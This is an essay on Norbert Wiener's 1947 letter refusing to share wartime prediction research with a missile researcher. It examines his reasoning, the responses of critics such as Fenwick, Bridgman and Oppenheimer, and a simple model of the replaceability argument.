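# Norbert Wiener's "A Scientist Rebels" and the case for refusing dangerous research

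## How the letter came to be written

In January 1947 the American magazine *Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter by Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiener was replying to a man who was working on a project concerning "controlled missiles", meaning guided missiles, and had asked him for a copy of a paper. Wiener had written the paper during the Second World War for the National Defense Research Committee, the US body that commissioned military research from civilian scientists. Wiener (1947) refused to supply it and added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

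The paper was government property, and Wiener told the man he was free to ask the government for it. Wiener refused to hand it over himself.

### Wiener and the anti-aircraft problem

Wiener was 52. A child prodigy, he had graduated from Tufts College at 14, taken a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at 18, and then gone to Cambridge, where G. H. Hardy's lectures turned him towards mathematics. He joined MIT in 1919 and stayed until his death in 1964.

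Wiener was not a pacifist. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes a January 1918 letter in which the young Wiener asks his father's permission to try to join the army, because he did not want to look back on himself "as a slacker". Later that year he computed ballistic tables at the Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, first as a civilian and then as a private.

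In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their peak, Wiener volunteered again. He wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and then spent the next few years on a device to help gunners on the ground hit aircraft (Najafi and Galison 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). His partner was the engineer Julian Bigelow.

A shell takes time to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. He has only the aircraft's track so far to go on, and the pilot is dodging. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener for The New York Review of Books, points out that one could estimate the dodging statistically but not calculate it.

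Wiener's answer was prediction theory, the mathematics of estimating a signal's future from its past. In its simplest form the forecast is a weighted sum of past positions. Let *x(t)* be the aircraft's deviation from a steady course at time *t*, let *α* be the flight time of the shell, and let *k(s)* be the weight on the deviation *s* seconds ago. The forecast of *x(t + α)* is then

$$\int_0^\infty k(s)\,x(t-s)\,ds$$

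and the job is to choose the weights that make the average squared miss as small as possible. If the statistical character of the track stays the same over time, the best weights satisfy

$$\varphi(\alpha+\tau)=\int_0^\infty k(s)\,\varphi(\tau-s)\,ds \quad \text{for all } \tau \ge 0$$

where *φ(τ)*, the autocorrelation, measures how strongly deviations *τ* seconds apart go together. The condition amounts to saying that the remaining error must have no correlation with anything the gunner has already observed. If it had any, he could use it to improve the forecast. Wiener was well prepared for this, having worked with the mathematician E. Hopf in the early 1930s on an integral equation of the same kind. A fuller version of the theory also allows for errors in the tracking itself.

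There is nothing about aircraft in the equation. Anyone who can measure *φ* for a signal can use the same method to forecast it.

Wiener wrote up the theory in a report whose title begins "The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists it as Report 370 in the committee's records, dated 1 February 1942. The missile researcher probably wanted this paper, though the letter gives no title. The report came out as an ordinary book in 1949.

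Wiener and Bigelow's gun predictor never saw combat. The Army could not wait for the hardware and took a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. Dyson doubts that the choice mattered much, since neither design was accurate enough to shoot down aircraft reliably until 1944, when shells were fitted with a radar-controlled fuse that exploded them near the target.

The work also led to cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1941 Bigelow taught Wiener about feedback, the engineering practice of measuring the difference between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, and using it to correct the machine. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth connected feedback loops in machines with similar ones in the human nervous system. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener Channeling Norbert in the 21st Century* traces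 how these ideas led to Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948).

Prediction and feedback are both useful to a missile designer. A gun crew cannot correct an ordinary shell after firing it, but a guided missile can keep measuring, forecasting and correcting its course until it reaches the target.

Many other people were also designing missiles. Stever, an engineer who surveyed the American programmes in the autumn of 1945, counts 11 projects for surface-to-air missiles in the Army Air Force alone in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002). These were the missiles most similar to the anti-aircraft gun. By 1946 the same service had 28 missile programmes of all kinds, though it cancelled half of them the next year. Stever visited Boeing and other companies and found the aircraft industry moving quickly into missile work. He then took a job at MIT helping to run Project Meteor, an air-to-air missile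 programme for the Navy, which offered to pay for equipment and research assistants if a professor's project suited its needs. Wiener's own university was therefore already building missiles when the request reached him.

### What Hiroshima changed

Wiener had no part in the atomic bomb, but he came fairly close. During the war Bush sent him to Columbia University to see Harold Urey, who needed help with the mathematics of separating uranium isotopes by diffusion. Wiener writes in his 1956 autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician*, that he didn't think he was specially qualified for the problem, was busy with his predictors, and showed so little enthusiasm that he heard no more about it. He did not refuse on principle, and only later had reason to be "most happy" that he had stayed out.

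By his own account, Wiener was startled by Hiroshima but not surprised, since he had known that the weapon was possible and had hoped that something in it would fail at the last minute. Dyson writes that Wiener was outraged and saw the bombing as a crime against humanity. Wiener's autobiography describes more mixed feelings. He was pleased that the war had ended without the heavy American casualties of an invasion of Japan, and he worried mostly about what would come next.

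Wiener thought people had always been willing to destroy on a huge scale but had lacked the means. A great war had needed the prolonged effort of millions, who therefore had some real share in it. Atomic weapons were expensive in total, but they were cheap enough per person killed that they no longer had to consume a nation's budget. A few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at no immediate risk to themselves, which made war, at least potentially, a matter of "private conspiracy".

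He also concluded that secrecy would outlast the war. Scientists had put up with it on the understanding that it was temporary, but they now held secrets on which the country's survival might depend, and he expected the police interest in their opinions to continue. Worse, he did not expect the secrets to last, so he thought scientists would be giving up their freedom for protection that would fail. By using the bomb, the United States had shown every other government that such a weapon worked and that its own independence might depend on getting one. He noted that an army in the field has ciphers meant to last an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but never for ever.

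Wiener also did not trust the administrators of the bomb project. They had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify the spending to Congress, which gave them a personal reason to want the weapon used. He saw no reason to think their judgment on the larger questions was better than his own.

Wiener finished dictating the book in 1955. He says that all these ideas went through his mind on the very day of Hiroshima, along with a foreboding of the anti-communist witch hunts that followed. That is so much for one day that hindsight has surely shaped his account. But two of the worries, about unlimited power in the wrong hands and about secrecy carried over into peacetime, already appear in the 1947 letter, so he did not invent those later.

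### The request

Wiener left two accounts of the request that do not match. In his autobiography, the story starts in the autumn of 1944, when he had been thinking about automatic factories and the unemployment they might cause, and had begun to wonder whether he should warn people. Then "a colleague" asked about his "newer work" for military purposes, and Wiener replied that he was not certain he should share it with him, or with the public at all.

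The printed letter is firmer, and it concerns a paper already written for the government. It cites the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a reason for refusing, so Wiener cannot have written it before August 1945. In an introductory note, the *Atlantic*'s editor dates the request to "less than two years after victory". The letter is better evidence than a memory from a decade later because it was written at the time. Wiener may have begun to worry about factories in 1944 and later confused that with the request. He may also have written 1944 by mistake for 1946, which would fit the events he describes next.

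The identity of the man who asked is uncertain too. The safest description is in the editor's note, which calls him "a research scientist of a great aircraft corporation". *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an admiring article in the Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action* that March, calls him only "another scientist". In *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, the historian Triclot describes him as an engineer from Boeing, but doesn't name him and cites only the letter, which does not mention Boeing. The identification is plausible, given what Stever saw of the company. The request is less likely to have come from the Air Force itself, because Wiener advises his correspondent to find the "proper avenues of approach" to a government organization, which would be strange advice to someone already inside one.

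Wiener showed the letter to a colleague with "a flair for journalism", who suggested that he send it to the *Atlantic* as the basis for a longer article. The magazine printed the letter with a note presenting Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served their country in the war. At the end of the printed version, Wiener says he is drawing other scientists' attention to the letter so that they can make up their own minds.

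Wiener had not thought hard about what this would mean for him. He later wrote that he was making a deep moral commitment, while the colleague who made the suggestion was committing himself to nothing. If he had seen that clearly, he added, he might have hesitated, though he would probably have dismissed the hesitation as cowardice.

### California and Harvard

Wiener soon had to act on this commitment, because he had already agreed to take part in two scientific meetings. One, on applied mathematics, was part of Princeton University's bicentennial. He still spoke there on prediction theory, though he knew the material could eventually have military uses. He counted on the abstractness of the talk and the "natural inertia" of his colleagues to keep anyone from using it quickly.

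Wiener then received an offer from California. A former MIT teacher who had returned to the University of California had been putting his name forward, without asking him, to head or advise a new project on computing machines. The Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, was to oversee the project, but Wiener thought it clear that the military would take up all its capacity for years. The post would also have meant secrecy, a police examination of his opinions and a lot of administrative work, and he believed these conditions would have broken him within months. With the *Atlantic* letter in mind, he felt he had to decline. He admits that he would probably have declined anyway, since he did not fancy himself as an administrator, so the refusal is weaker evidence of principle than it first appears.

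But it made the other meeting awkward. Harvard and the Navy were jointly holding a symposium on large calculating machines, and Wiener had promised a paper. He went to the organizer, Howard Aiken, who directed Harvard's Computation Laboratory, and explained that he could not turn down one military association and accept another. Wiener recalled that the symposium was about two weeks away, which puts the conversation shortly before Christmas 1946. He left believing that Aiken had time to take him off the list of speakers.

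The symposium ran from 7 to 10 January 1947. According to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, a published report on the meeting, 336 people from universities, industry and government attended. The Navy played a substantial part. Visitors previewed the Mark II calculator, which Harvard was assembling for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and which later went to a naval proving ground, and one of the talks was on firing tables for guns. Those who registered included Bigelow, Wiener's wartime partner, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, a founder of the mathematical theory of communication.

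After Wiener withdrew, Aiken crossed out his name on the printed programmes, which then went to the participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether the crossing-out had anything to do with the letter. He said it had, and that Aiken had agreed to the withdrawal. When the reporters went to Aiken, he took the affair for a plot to discredit him and turn his meeting into a scandal. Wiener thought nobody would have noticed if Aiken had removed the name properly.

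This is Wiener's account of the quarrel, and the surviving reports confirm only part of it. The programme in the published report lists no talk by him, which is consistent with a withdrawal but does not show how Aiken handled it. The *Harvard Crimson*, Harvard's student newspaper, covered the opening day in *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*. The story mentions two speakers who were absent through illness, one of them Harvard's president, but does not mention Wiener.

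## The argument of the letter, step by step

The letter is short, and Wiener moves back and forth in it between missiles and secrecy. If the passage on secrecy waits for a moment, the rest of Wiener's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. By custom, scholars give scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it.
2. Hiroshima and Nagasaki have made it clear that giving information "is not a necessarily innocent act".
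3. Scientists therefore have to reconsider the custom and limit it where lives depend on what they say.
4. Spreading information about a weapon makes it "practically certain" that someone will use the weapon.
5. The power ends up with the people whom the scientist "is least inclined to trust".
6. Guided missiles can only "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and they protect nobody at home.
7. Wiener does not want to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples".
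8. He must therefore take responsibility for whom he tells about his ideas.

Hence his two decisions, to withhold the paper and to hold back future work that militarists could misuse.

The step from 7 to 8 needs the unstated premise that someone who knowingly supplies information for a weapon has some part in what the weapon does. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) borrows the legal distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is creating one without noticing it when one should have. A man who burns the brush off his field in a dry summer is responsible for the damage next door in either case, even though he never intended it. The missile researcher had told Wiener what he was working on, so Wiener could not claim not to know. If the risk was unreasonable, handing over the paper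 would have been reckless.

Premise 2 has held up well. Ordinary scientific publication had already spread the basic principles of the atomic bomb by October 1945. That month, the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry told a public meeting that researchers all over the world knew them, as the *Harvard Crimson* reported in *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, said in a 1947 lecture at MIT that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals" (*Physics in the Contemporary World*, 1948).

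Premise 4 is too strong. Wiener was thinking of the atomic bomb, which the United States used three weeks after first testing it. But he knew that poison gas was a counterexample. In his autobiography, he recalls a wartime fear that the atomic project would produce only a radioactive poison, which international morality would forbid the country to use, as it had kept the Germans from using poison gas against cities. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, either. Wiener's prediction was more accurate for guided missiles, which armies have fired in most large wars since.

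Wiener claimed very little for the refusal itself. He conceded that the government owned the paper, and he told the man requesting it that he could get the material "with sufficient effort" even though it was out of print. Wiener could therefore protest only "pro forma", for form's sake. He was glad that the paper was hard to find because this let him raise the moral issue, not because it would slow the missile down. So he had granted most of the replaceability argument, the objection that refusing changes little because someone else will do the work.

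### The censor of his own ideas

Wiener attacks secrecy in the same letter in which he refuses to share his own work. During the war, military agencies had stopped scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking to one another. Wiener wrote that if this continued in peacetime, it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and finally to "the death of science".

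Wiener seems to mean irresponsibility literally. A physicist who sees only his own piece of a project may not know what the project is for, so he cannot answer for it. He also cannot check the other pieces, and science depends on people checking each other's work. Wiener later added a practical complaint in his autobiography, that the restrictions had at times hampered communication among the scientists more than they hampered enemy intelligence.

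Wiener admitted that he was acting as "the censor of my own ideas" and that this might sound arbitrary, but he answered that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". Under military secrecy, someone else decides what a scientist may say and need not tell him why. When Wiener withheld the missile paper, he knew how the requester planned to use it, made the decision himself and gave his reasons in public.

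The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman had taken a similar view after the First World War. Jalloh (2024) reports in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* that Bridgman signed a secrecy pledge while working for the Navy, although he disliked such pledges on principle. He was willing to keep secrets as a matter of his own honour, but when an officer asked him for an oath after he had left, he objected that the Navy already had his word and should have asked for any further guarantee before hiring him.

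Wiener's answer protects his own freedom but does nothing for anyone else's. A biologist who could use a theorem is no better off if its author withholds it than if a colonel does. In one respect he is worse off, because he can apply to the owner of a classified report, as Wiener reminded his correspondent, but he can't apply for a theorem he doesn't know exists. If many scientists followed Wiener's example, the published record would have gaps that readers couldn't detect.

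Wiener accepted some official secrecy. He later called secrecy about the atomic bomb "very necessary", though he expected it to fail. In 1947 he objected mostly to who controlled secrecy and how far they took it.

### Can a guided missile protect anyone?

Premise 6 is the weakest in the letter, though it was an understandable belief in January 1947. The best-known missiles of the war were the V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp, and neither could reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. Stever recalls that nobody yet had a dependable way of steering a missile to its target, especially across an ocean. Such an inaccurate missile is useful mainly for killing people in cities, above all if it carries an atomic bomb.

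But the armed forces were already planning other kinds of missile. Stever quotes an Air Force officer who warned in 1945 that enemies would eventually be able to launch surprise missile raids on the United States, and who had studied German plans for both air-defence and offensive missiles. In July 1947, six months after Wiener's letter appeared, the Air Staff ranked its missile work by priority. Missiles fired from aircraft came first, because bombers would need them to get through enemy defences and return. Ground-launched missiles with ranges under 150 miles came second, and air-defence missiles and detection and warning systems came third. The long-range missiles that best fit Wiener's description came fourth.

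Wiener's own war work counts against him too, since a surface-to-air missile is meant to do the same job as his gun predictor.

Wiener's view had some support, because atomic weapons had made defence much harder. In 1940 Britain could win by wearing the German bomber force down over months, even though many bombers got through each time. If every bomber carries an atomic bomb, the defenders have to stop nearly all of them. As late as 1949 the United States was not close to being able to do that. Its ground radars could not detect low-flying aircraft, its fighters' radars failed when pointed down at them, and one of Stever's colleagues called the country's air defence "scandalous and disgraceful". A well-informed person could therefore doubt that missiles would soon protect American cities. Wiener went much further and wrote that he could not conceive of their having any effect except to extend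 "the kamikaze way of fighting to whole nations".

He was wrong about that. The US Army placed Nike anti-aircraft missiles around American cities in the 1950s, although they never had to be used against an attack. Since 2023 Ukraine has used Patriot missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles aimed at Kyiv. Other guided missiles became accurate enough to hit a chosen building, so an attacker who wants to spare the people nearby can do so if he has chosen the right building.

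Intercontinental missiles with nuclear warheads came much closer to what Wiener feared. Their defenders usually argue that they protect civilians at home by deterring attack, because the other side would expect to lose more than it gained. Wiener does not discuss this argument and says only that possessing missiles would endanger the country by encouraging "the tragic insolence" of the military mind.

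Wiener could have justified his refusal without premise 6. He could have written that some of these missiles would probably kill civilians, that his paper might help to build them, and that he would have no say in how anyone used them. That is reason enough for one man to decline, but a much weaker reason for every other scientist to do so, since some of them might be working on the air-defence missiles.

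### Fenwick's objections

James Fenwick praised the letter in *Labor Action* and published his objections to it a week later, on 7 April 1947. If Wiener suppresses some results, Fenwick asked, doesn't he have to suppress them all, since nobody can tell in advance which ones the military will find useful?

This is the problem of dual use, in which the same research serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Wiener's mathematics is a good example. The autocorrelation used in a gunner's forecast also helps to make sense of brain waves. Wiener describes joining a group from MIT and the Massachusetts General Hospital that fed crude recordings of the brain's electrical activity into an autocorrelator, which turned an illegible mixture into a clear picture.

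Fenwick's question hardly weakens the refusal itself, because the missile researcher had said what his project was. It raises more doubt about Wiener's plans for future publications, because a mathematician deciding whether to publish a theorem usually hasn't been told how someone will use it. Douglas suggests a workable standard, which is to hold scientists responsible for what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. She thinks this is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, since they routinely discuss the implications of their work with each other. By that standard, Wiener could publish on brain waves and still decline to help with a missile. But he wrote that he would hold back work that "may do damage", which describes almost any work. Taken strictly, that goes further than refusing all help to military work, because it would also cover a good deal of peaceful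 work.

Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles but condone killing them by area bombing, the wartime practice of bombing whole districts of a city. The letter neither condones nor mentions area bombing. Fenwick had remarked in his first article that the atomic bomb, not the ruined German cities, made many scientists question their role. Wiener's autobiography partly supports this. He writes that the moral problem of warfare had not concerned him directly before the autumn of 1944, and that an atomic bomb differed very little from an ordinary bombardment for the people killed or wounded. His worry about destruction by a small group explains why he feared atomic weapons more, but not why the earlier bombing had troubled him less.

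Fenwick then asked why it was moral to kill a "civilian-soldier", someone the state had put into uniform, but not a civilian. Wiener relies on the ordinary distinction between people who are fighting and people who are not, but does not defend it in the letter.

Finally, Fenwick thought Wiener was blaming the wrong people. Scientists had told the armed forces about the military potential of nuclear fission, and had got the bomb programme adopted in spite of official short-sightedness. Albert Einstein, once a pacifist, had helped to start it. Oppenheimer agreed about the history, saying that physicists felt responsible for suggesting atomic weapons as well as for building them. This weakens Wiener's talk of "irresponsible militarists" but supports his conclusion, because if scientists can start a weapons programme, they can hardly leave all the responsibility for it to the generals. Wiener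 later spread the blame more widely, and saw "the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round" behind the decision to use the bomb.

Fenwick's remedy was socialism. He pointed out that Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war, and argued that only governments and big business could now pay for serious research. Under those conditions, he thought one scientist's refusal was bound to remain a "brave but utopian gesture".

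### Bridgman and Oppenheimer

Other critics denied that scientists had any responsibility for how their work was used. At the Harvard meeting in October 1945, Bridgman had said that responsibility for the atomic bomb fell on the government. He developed this view in "Scientists and Social Responsibility", a paper published in 1947 and again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1948. He argued that understanding nature takes everything people have, so they must be free of handicaps, and that scientific freedom was "essential" and artificial limits on tools or subject matter "unthinkable". *Time* magazine quoted him that year as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

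Bridgman did not think society could be trusted with what scientists gave it. In his 1957 lecture *Some of the Broader Implications of Science*, he said there was "no guarantee" of beneficent use and cited the military situation as evidence. So he accepted Wiener's worry but drew a different conclusion from it.

Bridgman had also worked on the bomb. Jalloh has pieced together how he measured the behaviour of uranium and plutonium under enormous pressures, work that contributed to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Jalloh does not think this makes Bridgman a hypocrite, because on Jalloh's reading he objected to responsibilities that other people impose on scientists, not to those that scientists take on voluntarily. Before the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, Bridgman even worried that the argument that the bomb would not explode the ocean might be weak. He was less concerned about the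 explosion itself, since nobody would survive to mind it, than about the public learning afterwards that scientists had taken the chance, and suppressing scientific freedom in response.

If Jalloh is right, Bridgman's argument hardly applies to the letter. Nobody imposed the refusal on Wiener, and he asked other scientists only to make "their own independent decisions". The argument would apply to a law or a professional code that required scientists to refuse.

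Douglas still thinks Bridgman was wrong. She argues that knowledge cannot outrank every other value, or people would hand over their children for chemical testing. Someone also has to think about consequences during the research, when often only the scientists can foresee them. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Hans Bethe had to work out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and nobody outside the project could have done it for him. If scientists refused this responsibility, outsiders would have to follow every stage of their research and have the power to change it, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas's later *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021) finds that recent statements of scientists' duties have also come to tie freedom to responsibility.

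Douglas's argument supports only part of Wiener's case. It requires scientists to weigh the risks of their work, but she expects most research to pass that test and finds it hard to justify forbidding any line of inquiry.

Oppenheimer's lecture appeared in the same issue of the *Bulletin* as Bridgman's paper. People remember it for the line "the physicists have known sin", which sounds like support for Wiener. But Oppenheimer went on to argue that no scientist can work out what his research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work, but he thought it had always been ineffective and always would be. In his view, it did little more than tell learned men "to be properly uncomfortable", and at worst it gave them an excuse to meddle in matters they knew nothing about.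 He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science" and to passing on the truths he had found.

Much of this is fair for a physicist studying cosmic rays, but it is less convincing for a paper written to help aim guns and now wanted for missiles. Wiener had also already agreed that his protest would be ineffective. Oppenheimer's better point is that scientists have a duty to pass on the truth. Wiener acknowledged that duty in premise 1 but decided that something else outweighed it, so his refusal sacrificed something his own profession valued.

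### The scientist and the elected government

The *Bulletin* printed comments on Bridgman's paper by several scientists, including the chemist Harold Urey and the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge. According to Jalloh, some of them treated responsibility as something a scientist takes on voluntarily or simply has as a citizen. But a citizen has only one vote, and the United States had an elected government to decide which weapons to build. Wiener had not been elected, and his skill in mathematics did not make him a better judge of foreign policy.

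Wiener replied that the officials were no better judges, and he gave his reasons in his autobiography. Several high officials of science had less than a tenth of his contact with scientists abroad, so they were in a worse position to guess how the world would react to the bomb. They had left themselves only weeks to think between the first test and Hiroshima. They had ignored the scientists who understood the weapon best and rejected a proposal to show it to Japanese observers before using it on a city. Wiener added that in many years of lonely scientific work he had finally proved to be right.

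Critics complained that scientists such as Urey and Einstein had political influence far beyond their political authority. The Harvard Crimson's 1955 editorial *Room for Argument* replied more generally that the same was true of ministers, doctors, educators and businessmen, so by this reasoning nearly everyone should keep quiet.

These replies would not be enough if Wiener had been trying to stop the missile programme. An official's judgement may be no better than Wiener's, but that doesn't make Wiener's better, and voters can at least remove the government that appointed the official. Wiener had no authority to overrule an elected government, but his own judgement was enough for deciding what he himself would do.

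The philosopher Wayne Leys, writing in *Physics Today* in March 1952, compared the scientist who suspects he is serving a bad cause to a mechanic who finds sawn-off shotguns in a car he is repairing. A mechanic does not normally ask where his customers are going, but this one will wonder whether he should call the police. If he does, Leys wrote, he stops practising his trade. A scientist who decides not to serve a warlord likewise acts as a citizen, using whatever political information he has, and should be ready to accept the consequences. Leys had little patience with scientists who demanded reform but panicked at the thought of losing their research privileges.

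The mechanic has more choices than that, however. He can stop work and let the men find another garage, or he can secretly cut the brakes. To justify stopping, he need only be free to turn work away, whereas cutting the brakes is defensible only if he is right about the men and nothing less drastic would do. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union and whom Leys mentions as a case of political naivety, took a decision away from the governments he worked for. Wiener left the government's decisions to the government, and he more or less told his correspondent where else to get what he wanted.

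Wiener's plan to hold back future work is closer to prevention, because a government cannot use a theorem he has not published. Even so, he would be withholding his own work rather than interfering with anyone else's. His fellow scientists would have the best grounds for complaint, since they expect one another to share important results.

The physicist Louis Ridenour, who answered Wiener in print in 1947, later helped the Air Force. Stever records that Ridenour became its first chief scientist and in 1950 took charge of a review of which guided missiles were most promising. An elected government was entitled to ask for his help, and he was entitled to give it, but that did not oblige Wiener to help too. Wiener might have been obliged to in wartime, when even Bridgman, who insisted on freedom, thought everyone should have to serve. But in January 1947 the country was at peace, and the man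 asking for the paper apparently worked for an aircraft company.

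## What a refusal can achieve

Wiener soon doubted that keeping his ideas to himself would do any good. His wartime work had convinced him that automatic factories were coming, and he feared they would put huge numbers of people out of work. Since the government claimed a right to keep secrets, he wondered whether he should claim one too and suppress his work. Wiener writes in his autobiography that he toyed with this for some time but gave it up as impossible, because his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". Even if he suppressed every word, other people would have the same ideas, and they might say less about the dangers.

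He was already arguing this in 1947, the year the letter appeared. In a passage he wrote then for *Cybernetics*, also circulated separately as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he warned that suppression would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought it better to explain the work to a large public and to stick to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some of his colleagues hoped that the understanding of society gained from cybernetics would outweigh the power it gave to the unscrupulous, but Wiener called that "a very slight hope".

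Refusing to help with a missile is consistent with thinking that nobody can suppress a whole field. But Wiener had also written that he did not expect to publish anything militarists could misuse, and he did not follow this strictly. His secret wartime report on prediction, which engineers called the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and difficult mathematics, was published as a book in 1949. It was probably the paper he had withheld from the missile researcher, and the book's title ends "with Engineering Applications", according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. If it was the same paper, the researcher had to wait two or three years at most, and less if he took Wiener's advice and asked the government.

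### Wiener turns to publicity

Wiener went first to trade unions, since their members had the most to lose from automatic factories. Senior officials in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions, listened sympathetically but could not take the matter any further. He thought union officials came straight from the workbench, spent their time on wages and shop-floor disputes, and had no training for larger questions.

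He had more luck with Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In August 1949 Wiener wrote him a letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, introducing himself and explaining that he had repeatedly tried to reach the labour movement. Reuther understood the problem and was willing to publicise Wiener's ideas in the union's journals. The two men corresponded for several years and, according to Triclot, considered a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but never set one up. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener never got the coordinated planning he wanted from the unions. More than a million American factory workers later lost their jobs to automation, 160,000 of them members of Reuther's union, although the effect on overall unemployment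 seems to have been much smaller than Wiener feared.

Managers also listened to Wiener. The Society for the Advancement of Management made him guest of honour at a dinner in Manhattan, and Time's *Come the Revolution* described him as a prophet to "shorthaired, hardheaded businessmen". When he spoke to mechanical engineers in December 1952, the audience was larger and much more aware of the social problems than the one he had addressed three years earlier, and he thought his warnings might deserve some of the credit. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts, however, that the New York Times commissioned an essay on the machine age from him in 1949, asked for two rewrites, and printed none of it for decades.

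Meanwhile Wiener kept refusing to help with any military work. In the autumn of 1945 he had written a letter of resignation to the president of MIT, saying that he meant to leave science because scientists had become the military's armourers and had no control over their research. The historian Ronald Kline, in the encyclopedia article *Wiener, Norbert*, thinks he may never have sent it. Wiener stayed in science but took no grants from the Defense Department. Most of the money for computing came from the armed forces or agencies close to them, which Triclot sees as one reason Wiener left the field and worked on prostheses for disabled people. These included devices to replace a lost sense, according to the biographical note in an edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

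Wiener's refusal lost him influence over computing, though IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) exaggerates in writing that his career was "short-circuited by this stance". He wrote a bestseller after the letter and received the National Medal of Science. The mathematician John von Neumann, who did accept government money, began building a computer at Princeton in 1946. Dyson records that Wiener recommended Bigelow, his partner on the gun predictor, to take charge of the hardware. In 1951 scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used that computer for calculations on the hydrogen bomb.

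### The replaceability argument in numbers

A simple formula makes the replaceability argument easier to examine. Let *H* be the harm a project will do if a scientist joins it, and let *r* be the probability that someone replaces him if he refuses. Let *d* be the share of the harm that his refusal prevents even when someone does replace him, because the project runs late or the work is worse. With probability 1 − *r* nobody takes his place and he prevents all of *H*. With probability *r* somebody does, and he prevents only *d* × *H*. On average, then,

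$$\text{harm avoided} = H \times [(1-r) + r \times d]$$

The numbers below are invented, with *H* set at 100.

| Case | *r* | *d* | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scientist refuses | 0.95 | 0.02 | 6.9 |
| One scientist refuses and a less careful one takes over | 0.95 | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Many scientists refuse together | 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 |

When one scientist refuses, 5 of the 6.9 points come from the small chance that nobody replaces him, and delay adds the other 1.9. If the replacement is careless enough to do more harm than he would have, *d* is negative. With *r* at 0.95, the refusal does no good once the replacement does about 5.3% more harm (0.05 divided by 0.95), and at 10% more it makes things worse. A collective refusal achieves far more, 51 points, because it makes replacements hard to find. Delay contributes only 1 of those points.

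Even 6.9 is probably too high. The formula counts the whole harm as prevented if nobody replaces the scientist, which is right only if the project can't go ahead without him. If his work accounts for a hundredth of the harm, *H* is 1 rather than 100 and he prevents 0.069. A large group is much more likely to be indispensable, which is another reason to expect more from a collective refusal. But the 51 points are what the whole group prevents, and one more person adds very little once the group is big enough.

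For Wiener's refusal, *H* covers only one paper's contribution to one missile project, and *r* is close to 1 because the government had the paper. The only remaining effect is the delay while the researcher went through official channels, and there is no evidence that this made any missile late.

Wiener had some idea why replacements were easy to find. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes Wiener's remark in *Cybernetics* that a certain blend of "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" would get a young scientist to work on guided missiles or the atomic bomb. In a later lecture at Wabash College, which *Time* reported in *The Danger of Importance*, he described how administrators had cut military research into small pieces and hired people for very specific tasks. He was complaining about what this did to scientists' minds, but it must also make them easier to replace, because someone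 who has to understand only a small piece of a project needs less training.

Scientists may be harder to replace at the start of a project. Fenwick pointed out that scientists had proposed the atomic bomb to the armed forces. If they had kept quiet, there might have been no project for anyone else to join. But scientists in several countries would have had to keep quiet, because physicists in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all raised the possibility of a bomb within about two years of the discovery of fission.

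### What the formula leaves out

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case much like the careless replacement. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. If he turns it down, it will go to someone with fewer scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George cannot treat his deepest convictions as just one more thing to weigh.

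Wiener wrote that he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, and this is probably the best defence of his refusal. The reason holds even if someone else supplies the paper the next day. But it is a reason for Wiener to avoid taking part, and it gives the people under the bombs no extra protection.

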